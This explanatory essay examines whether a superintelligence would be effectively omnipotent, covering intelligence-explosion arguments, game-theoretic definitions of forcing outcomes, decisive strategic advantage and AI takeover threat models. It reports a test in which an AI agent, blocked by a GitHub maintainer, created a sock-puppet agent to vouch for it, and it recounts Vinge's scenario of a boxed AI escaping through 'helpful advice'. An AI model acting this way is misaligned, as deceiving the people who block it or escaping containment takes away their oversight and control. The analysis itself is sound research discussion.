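# Would a superintelligence be effectively omnipotent relative to humans?

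## The claim and where it comes from

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans, and large groups of human experts, in virtually all cognitive tasks. None exists yet, and people who expect one disagree about how much it could do. Some hold that an AI able to improve itself would keep improving until it reached the limits set by physics, would do things that look like magic, and would leave humans with about as much say in the world as gorillas have now. Others answer that even a very clever machine would need electricity, factories and time, and that people would still control much of this.

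If a superintelligence could do whatever it liked, everything would depend on what it wanted when someone switched it on, because nobody could correct a mistake afterwards. If humans kept some control over it, they might be able to recover from mistakes, and it would be worth asking which kinds of control last.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps. The "dominance" camp expects the first state or company with superintelligence to be able to neutralise all its rivals easily. The "extinction" camp expects the superintelligence to escape its builders' control and then kill or permanently disempower everyone. The milder "replacement" camp expects AI to take over much of the work that people do, without giving anyone the means to defeat everyone else. The dominance and extinction camps disagree about who would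 hold the power but largely agree about how great it would be, and that shared assumption is the one in question here.

### What counts as superintelligence

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which describes it as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all ...". Bostrom left open how large the gap must be and which humans are the comparison.

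*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report written mostly at Google DeepMind, sets a concrete bar for superintelligence. The system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated, expert-level people who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and do so perhaps ten times faster. For a group of 20,000, that means beating 200,000 working years of expert effort in about one year. The report limits the group to 2010 technology because people with unlimited tools could spend the decade building a superintelligence and then give it the problem, in which case no machine could ever qualify.

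Both definitions concern performance at tasks, and neither mentions land, money or armies. Whether a superintelligence would be powerful is therefore a separate question that needs evidence. This is easy to overlook because strategy and persuasion are also tasks, but counting "taking over a country" as another task would make a superintelligence powerful by definition.

Bostrom also described three forms of superintelligence, which *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to his book, summarises. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and does best on jobs that can be split into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all, much as humans can do work that other animals cannot. The differences matter even for small jobs.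 In the guide's example, a person working at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching together find it only slightly sooner than one person would.

Bostrom thought that each form of superintelligence could eventually build the others, which would give them all the same "indirect reach". That seems plausible for minds that start near the human level, but less so for minds that start below it. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would arrive at any human insight. He concluded that the difference between fast thinking and better thinking is probably profound, and that most speculation about superintelligence covers only the fast kind.

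### What digital minds have that brains lack

Part of the case for expecting machines to surpass people rests on hardware rather than cleverness. According to Bostrom's figures, as reported in the reading-group guide, electronic components run about ten million times faster than neurons and can signal to one another about two million times faster. A data centre can also be far larger than a brain, which has to fit inside a skull.

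Genewein and colleagues add advantages that come from being software. A digital mind can read several books in seconds and hold far more in working memory than a person can. It can move to a better computer. Its owners can copy it exactly, including everything it has learned, and stop and restart the copies as needed. The copies can pool their experience, and identical ones can share the numerical corrections by which a neural network learns.

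Copying is probably the biggest of these. Raising and training a second great surgeon takes as long as it did for the first, while each copy of a trained AI takes minutes if there is hardware to run it on.

The amount of computing hardware is growing, and programs use it more efficiently each year. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly growth factors: 1.5 for computing power per dollar, 2.5 for spending and 3 for algorithmic efficiency. They round the product, 11.25, down to 10. At that rate, "effective compute" would grow by a factor of ten billion in ten years, enough to run ten billion copies for every one that runs today, which is more than the number of people alive. They stress that each factor is very uncertain, and larger models would use up some of the gain. They also list disadvantages of digital minds. Analog hardware such as the brain may be more energy-efficient in principle,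 and a digital mind has to convert signals back and forth to interact with the physical world.

### How the claim grew

The worry is about as old as the computer. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). He based this on ways computers might learn and improve their own abilities. The statistician I. J. Good added a more specific mechanism. He argued that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all such work could design a better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

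Good (1965) concluded in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He thought it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Vinge rejected the proviso. He wrote that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, and that the runaway would be "beyond any hope of control". He added that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He also argued that locking the machine up would fail. He compared it to a person shut in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of their own time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free.

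The prisoner in this example thinks a million times faster than the masters, so a year of the prisoner's thinking takes about half a minute of their time. The prisoner can spend what feels like centuries preparing each message, but must still wait while the masters read it and make up their minds. The masters may still take the advice.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and the research group he co-founded, then called the Singularity Institute, dismissed the idea of resentful robots but argued that an AI could endanger humans without malice. Humans need scarce resources to survive, and an AI might have other uses for those resources. This argument gives the AI a motive but leaves open whether it could get the resources.

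Bostrom did the most to turn the idea into an argument about power. In a short essay titled *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) called human brainpower arguably the chief rate-limiting factor in the development of civilisation. If so, removing that limit should greatly speed up invention, and in the text published by the website Edge he predicted that all sorts of theoretically possible technologies would be developed quickly. His 2014 book, also called *Superintelligence*, added the comparison with gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. It argued that an unfriendly superintelligence, once it existed, would prevent anyone from replacing it or changing its preferences, and that "our fate would be sealed." An argument map of the book, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, states the underlying thesis more bluntly: even an early superintelligence would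 have the means to bring any resources on earth, humans included, under its control. Bostrom warned in the book's preface, however, that many of its points were probably wrong.

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares defend the same conclusion with much less doubt in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare a war between humanity and a superintelligence to a cavalry regiment of 1825 meeting a modern army, as Kraus (2025) recounts in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. They think the machine would certainly win, though nobody can say how, just as a person playing the chess program Stockfish can be certain of losing without being able to predict a single move (AI Frontiers, *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, 2025). They also argue that an AI no smarter than a moderately gifted human genius would be enough to defeat humanity,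 given its speed and the number of copies it could run.

Kraus objects that intelligence is not the same as power, and that their takeover story depends on the AI getting past a series of obstacles that could have stopped it. In the analogies, the stronger side starts with the resources it needs. Stockfish has the same pieces as its opponent, under rules that neither side can change, and the modern army has weapons that somebody has already manufactured. This weakens the analogies, because it is disputed whether a superintelligence would start with comparable resources.

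Genewein and colleagues, by contrast, state flatly that a superintelligence would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", because physics and the theory of computation set limits that no amount of intelligence removes. They also decline to promise that it could cure ageing, reshape matter at will with tiny robots or restore the climate. They take superintelligence seriously and think it unlikely that AI will level off near the human level, so their view is hard to dismiss as a failure of imagination. But it doesn't refute Yudkowsky and Soares, whose argument requires only a machine that humans cannot stop. A machine could be subject to every physical limit and still be too powerful for humans to stop.

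### Where things stood in December 2026

AI systems have already done work that would make a specialist's career. Genewein and colleagues report that AI has proved that the equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time under an outside force. It has also proposed a proof, written in the proof-checking language Lean, of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the speed of quantum computers, and produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch. In software, it has translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and found, confirmed and drafted fixes for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the most widely used server operating system. Genewein and colleagues judge current models superhuman in many respects but not general enough to count as human-level across the board, so superintelligence has not arrived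 by either definition above.

The same systems sometimes get around people who block them. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. When a human maintainer blocked it, the agent set up a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and vouched for the first agent's request.

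Paul Christiano used that case in a series of public lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He helped invent the standard method of training AI on human ratings, and had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He opened by saying that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development went on as fast as possible. Days later he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that on the current path there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, and that humans would then have very little chance of competing with it or controlling it (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

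These are one expert's estimates, and he offered them as rough ones. He defined a takeover as a world in which AI systems are in charge and a person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. The US military is far from omnipotent, so a takeover in Christiano's sense could happen even if the grander claims about superintelligence were false.

### The argument in five premises

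This dispute is, at least in principle, open to evidence. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract chains of reasoning from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI. Optimists and pessimists differed over forecasts and over what causes what. They rarely disagreed about present facts, and on this topic values were not the main thing dividing them. For instance, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun expects breakthroughs to spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead, while Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine.

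Put together from the writers above, the case for something close to omnipotence runs as follows.

1. There is much headroom above humans. In most of the tasks that matter, the best possible performance lies far beyond what people manage.
2. Self-improvement would use that headroom up. AI systems would do the research that makes the next systems more capable, and the loop would keep going until physics stopped it.
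3. Thinking can replace most other inputs. A good enough mind would need few experiments, little new data and not much time for building.
4. Superior ability becomes power over people. Whoever is much better at strategy, invention and persuasion gets their way against those who are worse.
5. Humans would have no leverage left. Nothing they could do or withhold would change what the superintelligence achieved, or even what it cost.

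The conclusion depends on all five premises. If each has an 80% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are true is about one in three. The premises also rest on different kinds of evidence, from the theory of computation to the history of wars, so each has to be tested separately. A premise that is false as stated may still be true in a weaker but alarming form. For example, a superintelligence that needed human labour for its first ten years would not satisfy the fifth premise, but it could be very dangerous after that.

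## What "effectively omnipotent" means

The word "omnipotent" comes from theology, where philosophers have long debated what it can coherently mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omnipotence* begins with the strongest sense, which Descartes seems to have accepted: the power to bring about anything, including contradictions. Aquinas and Maimonides rejected that sense. If an agent could make a shapeless cube, a shapeless cube would be possible, but it is not. The entry settles on a comparative sense, "maximal power", which a being has if no being could have more power overall.

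The paradox of the stone is that whether or not an omnipotent being could make a stone too heavy for itself to move, there seems to be something it cannot do. According to the Encyclopedia, such a stone is impossible if the being is omnipotent by nature, so being unable to make it does not show a lack of power. A being that merely happens to be omnipotent could make the stone, move it, and later give up the power to move it.

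Even a maximally powerful being cannot do everything. It cannot change the past, and it may lack some particular power that a weaker being has. The entry lists Plato's freely deciding to write a dialogue among the things an omnipotent agent may be unable to bring about. The agent could make Plato write, but then the decision would arguably not be free. A superintelligence would face the same difficulty with someone's uncoerced consent, which it might well get but could not force.

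The entry also says that "power is ability plus opportunity", so an agent with every ability is not omnipotent if circumstances keep it from using its abilities. It argues, against the philosopher Richard Swinburne, that two omnipotent agents cannot coexist. If one tries to move a feather while the other tries to hold it still, at least one fails. Whether an agent is omnipotent therefore depends on which other agents are around. Two superintelligences might each be able to do as they liked with humans who had no other help, while neither could get its way against the other.

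The useful definition of effective omnipotence for an AI is the power to bring about any physically possible outcome it wants, whatever humans do to prevent it. Nobody can list every physically possible outcome, and curing ageing, which Genewein and colleagues decline to promise, may not be one of them. If it isn't, an AI that failed to cure ageing could still be effectively omnipotent.

### Forcing an outcome

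Game theory gives "whatever humans do" an exact meaning. A strategy specifies a move for every position that might come up. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Games*, a strategy is winning if the player who uses it wins whatever the other player does. *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games* extends the idea from winning to any result. A group of players is "effective" for a set of states if it can guarantee that the game ends in one of them.

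Let s be a strategy for the superintelligence, t a joint strategy for all humans, and X the set of outcomes that the superintelligence would accept. It can force X if

there is an s such that, for every t, playing s against t leads to an outcome in X.

The order of the two phrases matters. "For every t there is an s" is a much weaker claim, because it means only that each human plan has some answer, which the superintelligence could use if it knew the plan. To force the outcome, it needs one strategy that works against all human plans. That strategy can react to whatever the superintelligence observes along the way, but not to what people hide. The two claims would be equivalent if the superintelligence had perfect knowledge of the humans' plans.

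The size of X matters too. A player who can force a win can also force "a win or a draw", since the second set contains the first, but a player who can force "a win or a draw" may not be able to force a win. Being able to guarantee each of two outcomes also doesn't mean being able to guarantee them together. A firm with money for only one factory can guarantee either a factory in Leeds or one in Lyon, but not both.

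Denying that a superintelligence would be effectively omnipotent is not the same as claiming that humans could stop it, because there may be outcomes that it cannot force and humans cannot prevent. Ernst Zermelo's theorem rules this out for finite two-player games in which the players take turns, see everything and chance plays no part. In such a game, either one side can force a given outcome or the other can prevent it. But real conflicts involve secrets, simultaneous moves and luck, and often neither side can guarantee the result it wants.

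This definition treats humans as a coalition, and a group can often guarantee outcomes that none of its members could guarantee alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasoning About Power in Games* includes coalitions among the basic ingredients of games, and its running example is six European states deciding whether to adopt a border-protection scheme. In the definition above, t covers everything that eight billion people could do if they acted together, which is a generous assumption about human cooperation.

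### Four grades of relative power

Writers on superintelligence tend to slide from one claim about power to a much stronger one. The essay *The Power of Intelligence* remarks that people often take it for granted that a superintelligence's power will be practically unbounded. At least four claims hide in that assumption:

1. Superiority: the AI does better than people at every task.
2. Reliable victory: the AI wins any given contest with people.
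3. Effective omnipotence: the AI can force any physically possible outcome.
4. Costless omnipotence: the AI can force any such outcome, and nothing humans do makes it slower or more expensive.

A costlessly omnipotent AI is also effectively omnipotent. An effectively omnipotent AI can reliably win any contest that it is physically possible to win, because winning is one of the outcomes it can bring about, though it may have to cheat. Neither implication holds in reverse. For example, an AI might win every lawsuit and election it entered, one at a time, and still lack the resources to remake the world as it pleased.

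Superiority implies none of the others, as some simple games show, and none of them implies superiority. For example, an agent that commanded every army on earth could get its way in almost everything and still be a worse chemist than many of its subjects.

Effective and costless omnipotence differ only if an "outcome" means an end state, such as who controls the port, with the route left open. If an outcome were a whole course of events, "the AI controls the port by Friday and loses no robots" would be an outcome too. An AI able to force every physically possible outcome could then force that one if it were possible, and the two grades would be the same. The distinction matters because an AI that is sure to win, but only by losing half its data centres, has a reason to offer terms.

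### What simple games show

In noughts and crosses, two players who make no mistakes always draw. Many children learn to play perfectly, and no one can play better than that. *The Power of Intelligence* imagines a mind with arbitrarily high cognitive ability, bound only by physical law, and points out that its limits would also apply to anything less intelligent. A child who plays perfectly can hold even that mind to a draw, and therefore any AI that anyone ever builds. Unbreakable ciphers give people a similar guarantee with more practical use.

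However, the guarantee covers only moves on the board. A superintelligence could offer the child sweets to put a cross in the wrong square, and nobody has shown that the child can avoid losing when bribes and other influence off the board are allowed.

Matching pennies has no perfect move at all. Each player secretly chooses heads or tails, and both reveal their choices at once. If the choices match, the superintelligence wins a penny from the human; if they differ, the human wins a penny. Suppose that the human tosses a fair coin and shows whatever comes up, while the superintelligence shows heads with probability p. Its expected gain per round, in pennies, is

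p × (½ × 1 + ½ × (−1)) + (1 − p) × (½ × (−1) + ½ × 1) = 0.

Both brackets equal zero, so p makes no difference. Even if the superintelligence chose p using a complete model of the human's brain, it would only break even on average, because each of the human's two choices is beaten by a different reply.

The coin protects a human only if the tosses are random and stay secret. An opponent that could film the coin or tamper with it would do better. People who choose by whim instead are also easier to exploit. If someone shows heads 60% of the time, an opponent who always shows heads gains 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 pennies a round, or about twenty pennies in a hundred rounds. Even with a fair and secret coin, breaking even on average is little help when a single loss would be disastrous. A human who had to win ten rounds in a row to survive would have one chance in 1,024, even though the superintelligence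 couldn't force a win in any single round.

A chess grandmaster playing a beginner wins practically every game, but may well lose a knight or several pawns on the way, sometimes on purpose. The grandmaster can therefore rely on winning, but not on winning with all sixteen pieces, which is a narrower outcome.

Even "force" is too strong a word here, because the game-theoretic definition requires a win against every possible strategy, including one in which a beginner happens to play forty excellent moves in a row. That is very unlikely, so in practice the grandmaster needs to beat only the strategies that a beginner could find and carry out.

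The same relaxation makes sense for humans facing a superintelligence. A sequence of actions that would save humanity is no help if no human would ever think of it. So "whatever humans do" should mean whatever people could think of, agree on and carry out, and "force" should mean success with near certainty. This definition makes effective omnipotence easier to reach than the strict one does, and it is closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind when they compare humanity to someone playing Stockfish. The answer then depends partly on facts about people, such as whether rival governments could agree to switch off their data centres on the same day.

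### Decisive strategic advantage and efficiency

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other assets large enough to achieve complete world domination. An effectively omnipotent AI would have such an advantage, because world domination is one of the many physically possible outcomes it could bring about. But an AI with the advantage need not be effectively omnipotent. It might rule the world and still depend on human technicians to keep its power stations running, and it might be no closer to curing ageing. The advantage only means that it could reliably win control of the world, though that control would let it decide most later conflicts in its own favour.

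According to the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, whether a technology gives such an advantage depends on the circumstances, since one that would have let someone dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. An AI that destroyed both civilisation and itself would not have achieved domination, which the entry says may be a much higher bar than destruction because a ruler may have to be safe from every present and future attack.

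That is why Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, proposes a lower threshold, a "major strategic advantage", which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. Sotala's examples include an AI that acts too early and fails to take over, but kills hundreds of millions of people in the attempt. An AI may also seek only a position from which it can act more freely and hold off stronger AIs, without trying to take over the world.

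In Yudkowsky's sense, an agent is efficient relative to humans if they cannot predict any systematic error in its beliefs or find a better strategy for getting what it wants, given the options it has. It may not know exactly how many hydrogen atoms a star contains, but nobody could predict that its estimate would be 10% too high, because it could follow the same reasoning and correct the estimate. Similarly, share prices in heavily traded markets are often wrong, but hardly anyone can reliably say in which direction.

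Companies fail this test. A company's share price often jumps when it sacks its chief executive, because outsiders had recognised for years that keeping the executive was a mistake. A modern chess program passes the test relative to an ordinary player, who should conclude that they have missed something when one of its moves looks foolish.

Efficiency adds a demanding requirement to superiority. An AI could outperform people at every task on average and still occasionally make a mistake that a human would catch. It could also be better than people at spotting errors overall and still miss some that a person could see. This weakens the argument that a superintelligence would avoid such mistakes by predicting where its plans would go wrong better than people can and fixing every error it foresaw.

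Efficiency doesn't guarantee victory either, because an efficient player is still limited to the options available to it. It draws at noughts and crosses, breaks even against the coin-tosser, and loses at chess if it starts with a bare king against a competent opponent with a queen. Efficiency does undermine the common reassurance that the AI would fail by overlooking something obvious to the person offering the reassurance. A critic of the takeover story has to argue instead that none of the AI's available moves would work.

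### Intelligence, capability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that talk of superintelligence confuses the question. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they set intelligence aside and distinguish a system's capability from its power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment". Their main evidence is human history. People today differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, but knowledge and tools have made them able to alter the planet's climate. In a sense, then, modern humans are already "superintelligent" compared with people who had no technology.

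On this view, more capability gives AI more power, and more power leads to a loss of human control. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability will probably keep rising indefinitely. They want to stop greater capability from leading to greater power, for instance by auditing AI systems and restricting what each can access. People who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can do this for long, so they concentrate on giving powerful AI the right goals. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a later restatement, describes a long causal chain between gains in capability and effects on society.

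The distinction between capability and power is sound, and it matches the Encyclopedia's formula of ability plus opportunity. A brilliant system on an isolated computer has great ability but very little power. However, Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude military AI from their analysis, and armed force is one of the most direct ways to turn capability into power.

They also see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with AI, though they grant that in chess the human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine. Genewein and colleagues consider but set aside a definition that generalizes the chess case, under which an AI is superintelligent if it performs virtually as well alone as it does with a large group of humans. Both comparisons assume that the AI is helping. People trying to resist a superintelligence would have to rely on other systems they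 could trust, which might be much weaker.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) objects that replacing "intelligence" with "power" obscures something important. It cites a tongue-in-cheek paper by Garfinkel and colleagues, who used the standard objections to superintelligence to prove that no machine could be larger than a human. Like intelligence, size has no single scale, so a long, thin snake might count as bigger or smaller than a person depending on the measure, but a jumbo jet is still larger than a person. Similarly, nobody can say whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew, and anyone who ignored that would make poor predictions about Mozart and the shrew. This is a good defence of the word "superintelligence", but it doesn't show how much power a given gap in intelligence would bring.

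Another reply is that intelligence, in the broad sense, includes the ability to acquire power. The formal measure that Genewein and colleagues borrow from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter supports this. Under that measure, intelligence is an agent's average performance across all computable tasks, weighted toward simpler ones. Doing well at many of these tasks requires gathering resources or getting past opponents, so an agent with a high enough score must be good at both.

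But the measure is an average across environments, so even AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score, does not get the best result in every one. No computer could run AIXI exactly, either. A real superintelligence would begin in one particular situation, perhaps in a data centre whose owners control the electricity, and a high average score doesn't guarantee that it could escape.

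Still, the reply is right that opportunity isn't fixed. A capable agent can earn money, get into other computers and recruit helpers, as the agent on GitHub did in a small way when it created an ally to vouch for it. But for each of these gains, it has to compete with whoever already holds the money, the access or the authority to refuse. Even an AI that is better than its opponents at every task has to win enough of these contests, starting with whatever its owners have given it.

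## The argument that self-improvement runs to the physical limits

An AI that could improve itself could go beyond the abilities its owners gave it before it had to fight for power. It could build a more capable successor, the successor could do the same, and the latest version might be far ahead by the time anyone opposed them. People who expect near-omnipotence usually add that only the laws of physics would end this process. They are claiming both that each round of improvement comes sooner than the last and that the rounds continue until physics rules out another. The case for the first claim is much better developed than the case for the second.

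### From a better designer to an explosion

Good considered it beyond question that a machine able to design better machines would set off an intelligence explosion. But his premises don't specify how much better each new machine would be or how much work it would take. If each machine were 1% better than the last but took ten times as much work, his premises would be true and there would be no explosion.

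In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) restates the argument as separate premises, so that a critic has to say which one fails. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI, that AI will soon lead to AI+, and that AI+ will soon lead to AI++. He qualifies each premise with "absent defeaters", meaning unless a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention gets in the way.

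The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people build the AI. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if engineers can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Sex produces human-level intelligence but is not extendible, he notes, because better sex does not produce more intelligent children. Copying a human brain into a computer more accurately would also stop producing more intelligent systems beyond a certain point. Machine learning is probably extendible, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Companies now build their leading systems this way, so this step looks stronger than it did in 2010.

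The explosion happens in the step from AI+ to AI++. Suppose the first AI+ is 10% more intelligent than its creator and can build a machine 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on. After 49 such increases, the newest machine would be more than 100 times as intelligent as the original creator. This requires what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He considers this the most crucial assumption in the argument and describes how it could fail. A 10% gain might lead to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The total gain would then never exceed about 21%, however many generations there were.

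Chalmers defends the thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He suggests that the difference in their design ability was fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs "nothing of importance". This is thin evidence, because Turing also had training, colleagues and much earlier mathematics to build on. We can also infer little from two humans about whether greater intelligence would still bring proportionate gains in design ability by the fortieth generation of machines.

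The argument doesn't need a single scale of intelligence. Chalmers shows that it would work for any ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, as long as other abilities rise with it. He considers it an open question how far they would rise. Repeatedly improving an AI's programming ability might do little for its skill at war or persuasion, although a very good programmer might be able to build a separate system that was persuasive.

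### Returns on thinking

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) reframed the argument as a question of how much thinking ability an AI gains in return for the thinking it invests in improving itself. He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. The average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to is called k. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1.

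Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. Output grew that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons were released late. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same k, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. The pace of growth therefore depends on how soon each return arrives as well as how large it is. An AI that rewrites its own code might see the benefit within hours, while one that needs a new chip factory must wait years. Yudkowsky expects an AI to choose the quick returns. If the AI can keep reinvesting, an investment that grows by a tenth of a percent an hour grows about 6,300-fold in a year, far more than one that multiplies a hundredfold over the same year.

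He sketches three outcomes. In the "fizzle", returns are so poor that self-improvement peters out. In the "combustion", which he attributes roughly to the economist Robin Hanson, AI speeds up the whole economy until its doubling time is between a month and a year, but no single AI accounts for much of the progress. In the "explosion", one AI improves itself so quickly that it leaves everybody else behind. The combustion is easy to overlook, but progress could accelerate enormously without any one system becoming much more powerful than its rivals.

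Yudkowsky's main evidence for an intelligence explosion comes from human evolution. It did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from the earlier *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so the returns on improving brains do not seem to have collapsed. Evolution made those gains by blind trial and error, and our ancestors could not use their growing intelligence to redesign their own brains, whereas an AI could redesign itself. He admits that this summary is heavily oversimplified. The evidence counts against the idea that improvement naturally stalls near the human level, but it covers only the stretch from ape-like brains to ours and can't show how returns behave far above that.

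### Why speed and endpoint are separate

Chalmers cautiously makes the endpoint claim, writing that speed and intelligence "might be pushed to the limits of what is physically possible". But his formal argument ends at AI++, and he allows that the proportionality thesis may hold for only a limited number of generations, provided they are enough to reach superintelligence. In a reply to 26 commentaries, also titled *The Singularity*, he defined an intelligence explosion as a rapid increase to superintelligence, without reference to physical limits.

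Yudkowsky expects an AI's changes to its own code to "hit a ceiling". He also thinks that exactly how powerful a superintelligence becomes hardly matters for policy once it is more powerful than the rest of the world economy. He therefore doesn't need the claim that self-improvement runs to the physical limits. The claim matters more to anyone arguing for effective omnipotence, because a machine that stopped improving well below those limits would be less likely to be able to do everything physics allows.

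In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala first asks how much more capable than humans AI could become and then, separately, how easily it could get there. He points out that even if there are real limits on prediction, humans may be nowhere near them.

Whether self-improvement speeds up is a separate question from whether it reaches the physical limits. Suppose, purely for illustration, that physics allows AI software to become a trillion times more efficient than it is today, which is about forty doublings. Software that doubled in efficiency every year would get there in forty years, even if the doublings never sped up. If instead the first doubling took a year and each later one took half as long as the one before, ten doublings would take less than two years. But if the useful ideas then ran out, the software would be about a thousand times more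 efficient than at the start and would still need to improve about a billionfold to reach the limit.

Chalmers distinguishes a "speed explosion", in which machines think faster and faster, from an "intelligence explosion", in which they think better and better. In his example, a machine needs two years of its own time to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. The first generation takes two years, the next takes one, and so on, so all the generations fit into four years. After ten of them, the newest machine would be 1,024 times as fast but only about 2.6 times as intelligent. If Vinge was right that speeding up a dog's mind would not produce human insights, most of the growth would be in speed, the less impressive of the two.

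### A growth model with one parameter

The speed claim is easiest to examine for software, because software can improve without new factories. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work a fixed stock of chips can do with it. Let R be all the research that has gone into the software so far. Set both to 1 at the start and suppose that

A = R^r.

The exponent r, called the returns parameter, is the number of times efficiency doubles each time total research doubles. Suppose also that AI does all the research and that the pace of research is proportional to A.

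For A to double, R must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the previous one. But the AI doing the work is now twice as efficient, so the time per doubling changes by a factor of

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

If r is above 1, this factor is below 1 and the doublings speed up. If r is below 1, they slow down. The table assumes the first doubling takes twelve months.

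| r | Length of each doubling, relative to the one before | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000 times) | Time for forty doublings (about a trillion times) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 53 years | 418,000 years |
| 0.9 | 1.08 | 14 years | 259 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 10 years | 40 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 years | 9.1 years |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 4.4 years | 4.8 years |

At r = 1.5, the doublings take 12 months, then 9.5, then 7.6, then 6. The endless series adds up to 12 ÷ (1 − 0.794), or about 58 months. At r = 0.7, the second doubling takes 16 months and the third takes 22.

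Efficiency can't become infinite, so if r starts at 1.5, something must lower it or otherwise slow the loop before the 58 months are up. The formula doesn't determine when this would happen. It could be after five doublings or after fifty, so the claim that it would happen only at the physical limits needs support from outside the formula. At r = 0.7, progress slows but never stops, so software would eventually reach any finite limit if somebody kept the process going long enough.

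Twelve months may be a cautious estimate for the first doubling. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance has been falling by a factor of three to six each year, which means efficiency has doubled every 4.6 to 7.6 months. If the first doubling took 4.6 months, the series at r = 1.5 would end in less than two years. However, human researchers achieved these gains while their stocks of chips were growing fast, so the pace is only a rough guide to what AI would manage with a fixed stock.

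A measures efficiency rather than ability. In Yudkowsky's example, raising a chess program's Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, by equal steps requires repeatedly multiplying its computing power. Even explosive growth in efficiency could therefore produce fairly steady growth in skill. But a fixed lead in Elo points means a fixed chance of winning, so a lead that keeps growing soon leaves the weaker player with almost no chance.

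### Estimates of r and of the room for improvement

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives estimates of r for three kinds of AI: computer vision, language models, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. Much of the probability lies above 1, but the ranges are wide and include values below 1. In the table, raising r from 0.9 to 1.2 cuts the time for a trillionfold gain from 259 years to about nine.

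More careful statistics alone may not narrow the ranges. Estimating r requires measuring how much research went into a field and how much its software improved, and the available measures of both are very imperfect. Even with perfect records, an r of 1.2 over the last ten doublings wouldn't guarantee 1.2 over the next ten.

Estimates of how far software could improve are even less reliable. In the online discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, one of its authors said the paper's estimate came from interviewing people about how software might become more efficient than the brain, asking them to guess the gains, and having others review the results. The author called the estimate "especially speculative" and agreed with a critic that the range should be much wider, which would make really dramatic explosions more likely. But widening the range in both directions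 would also make it more likely that self-improvement stops early.

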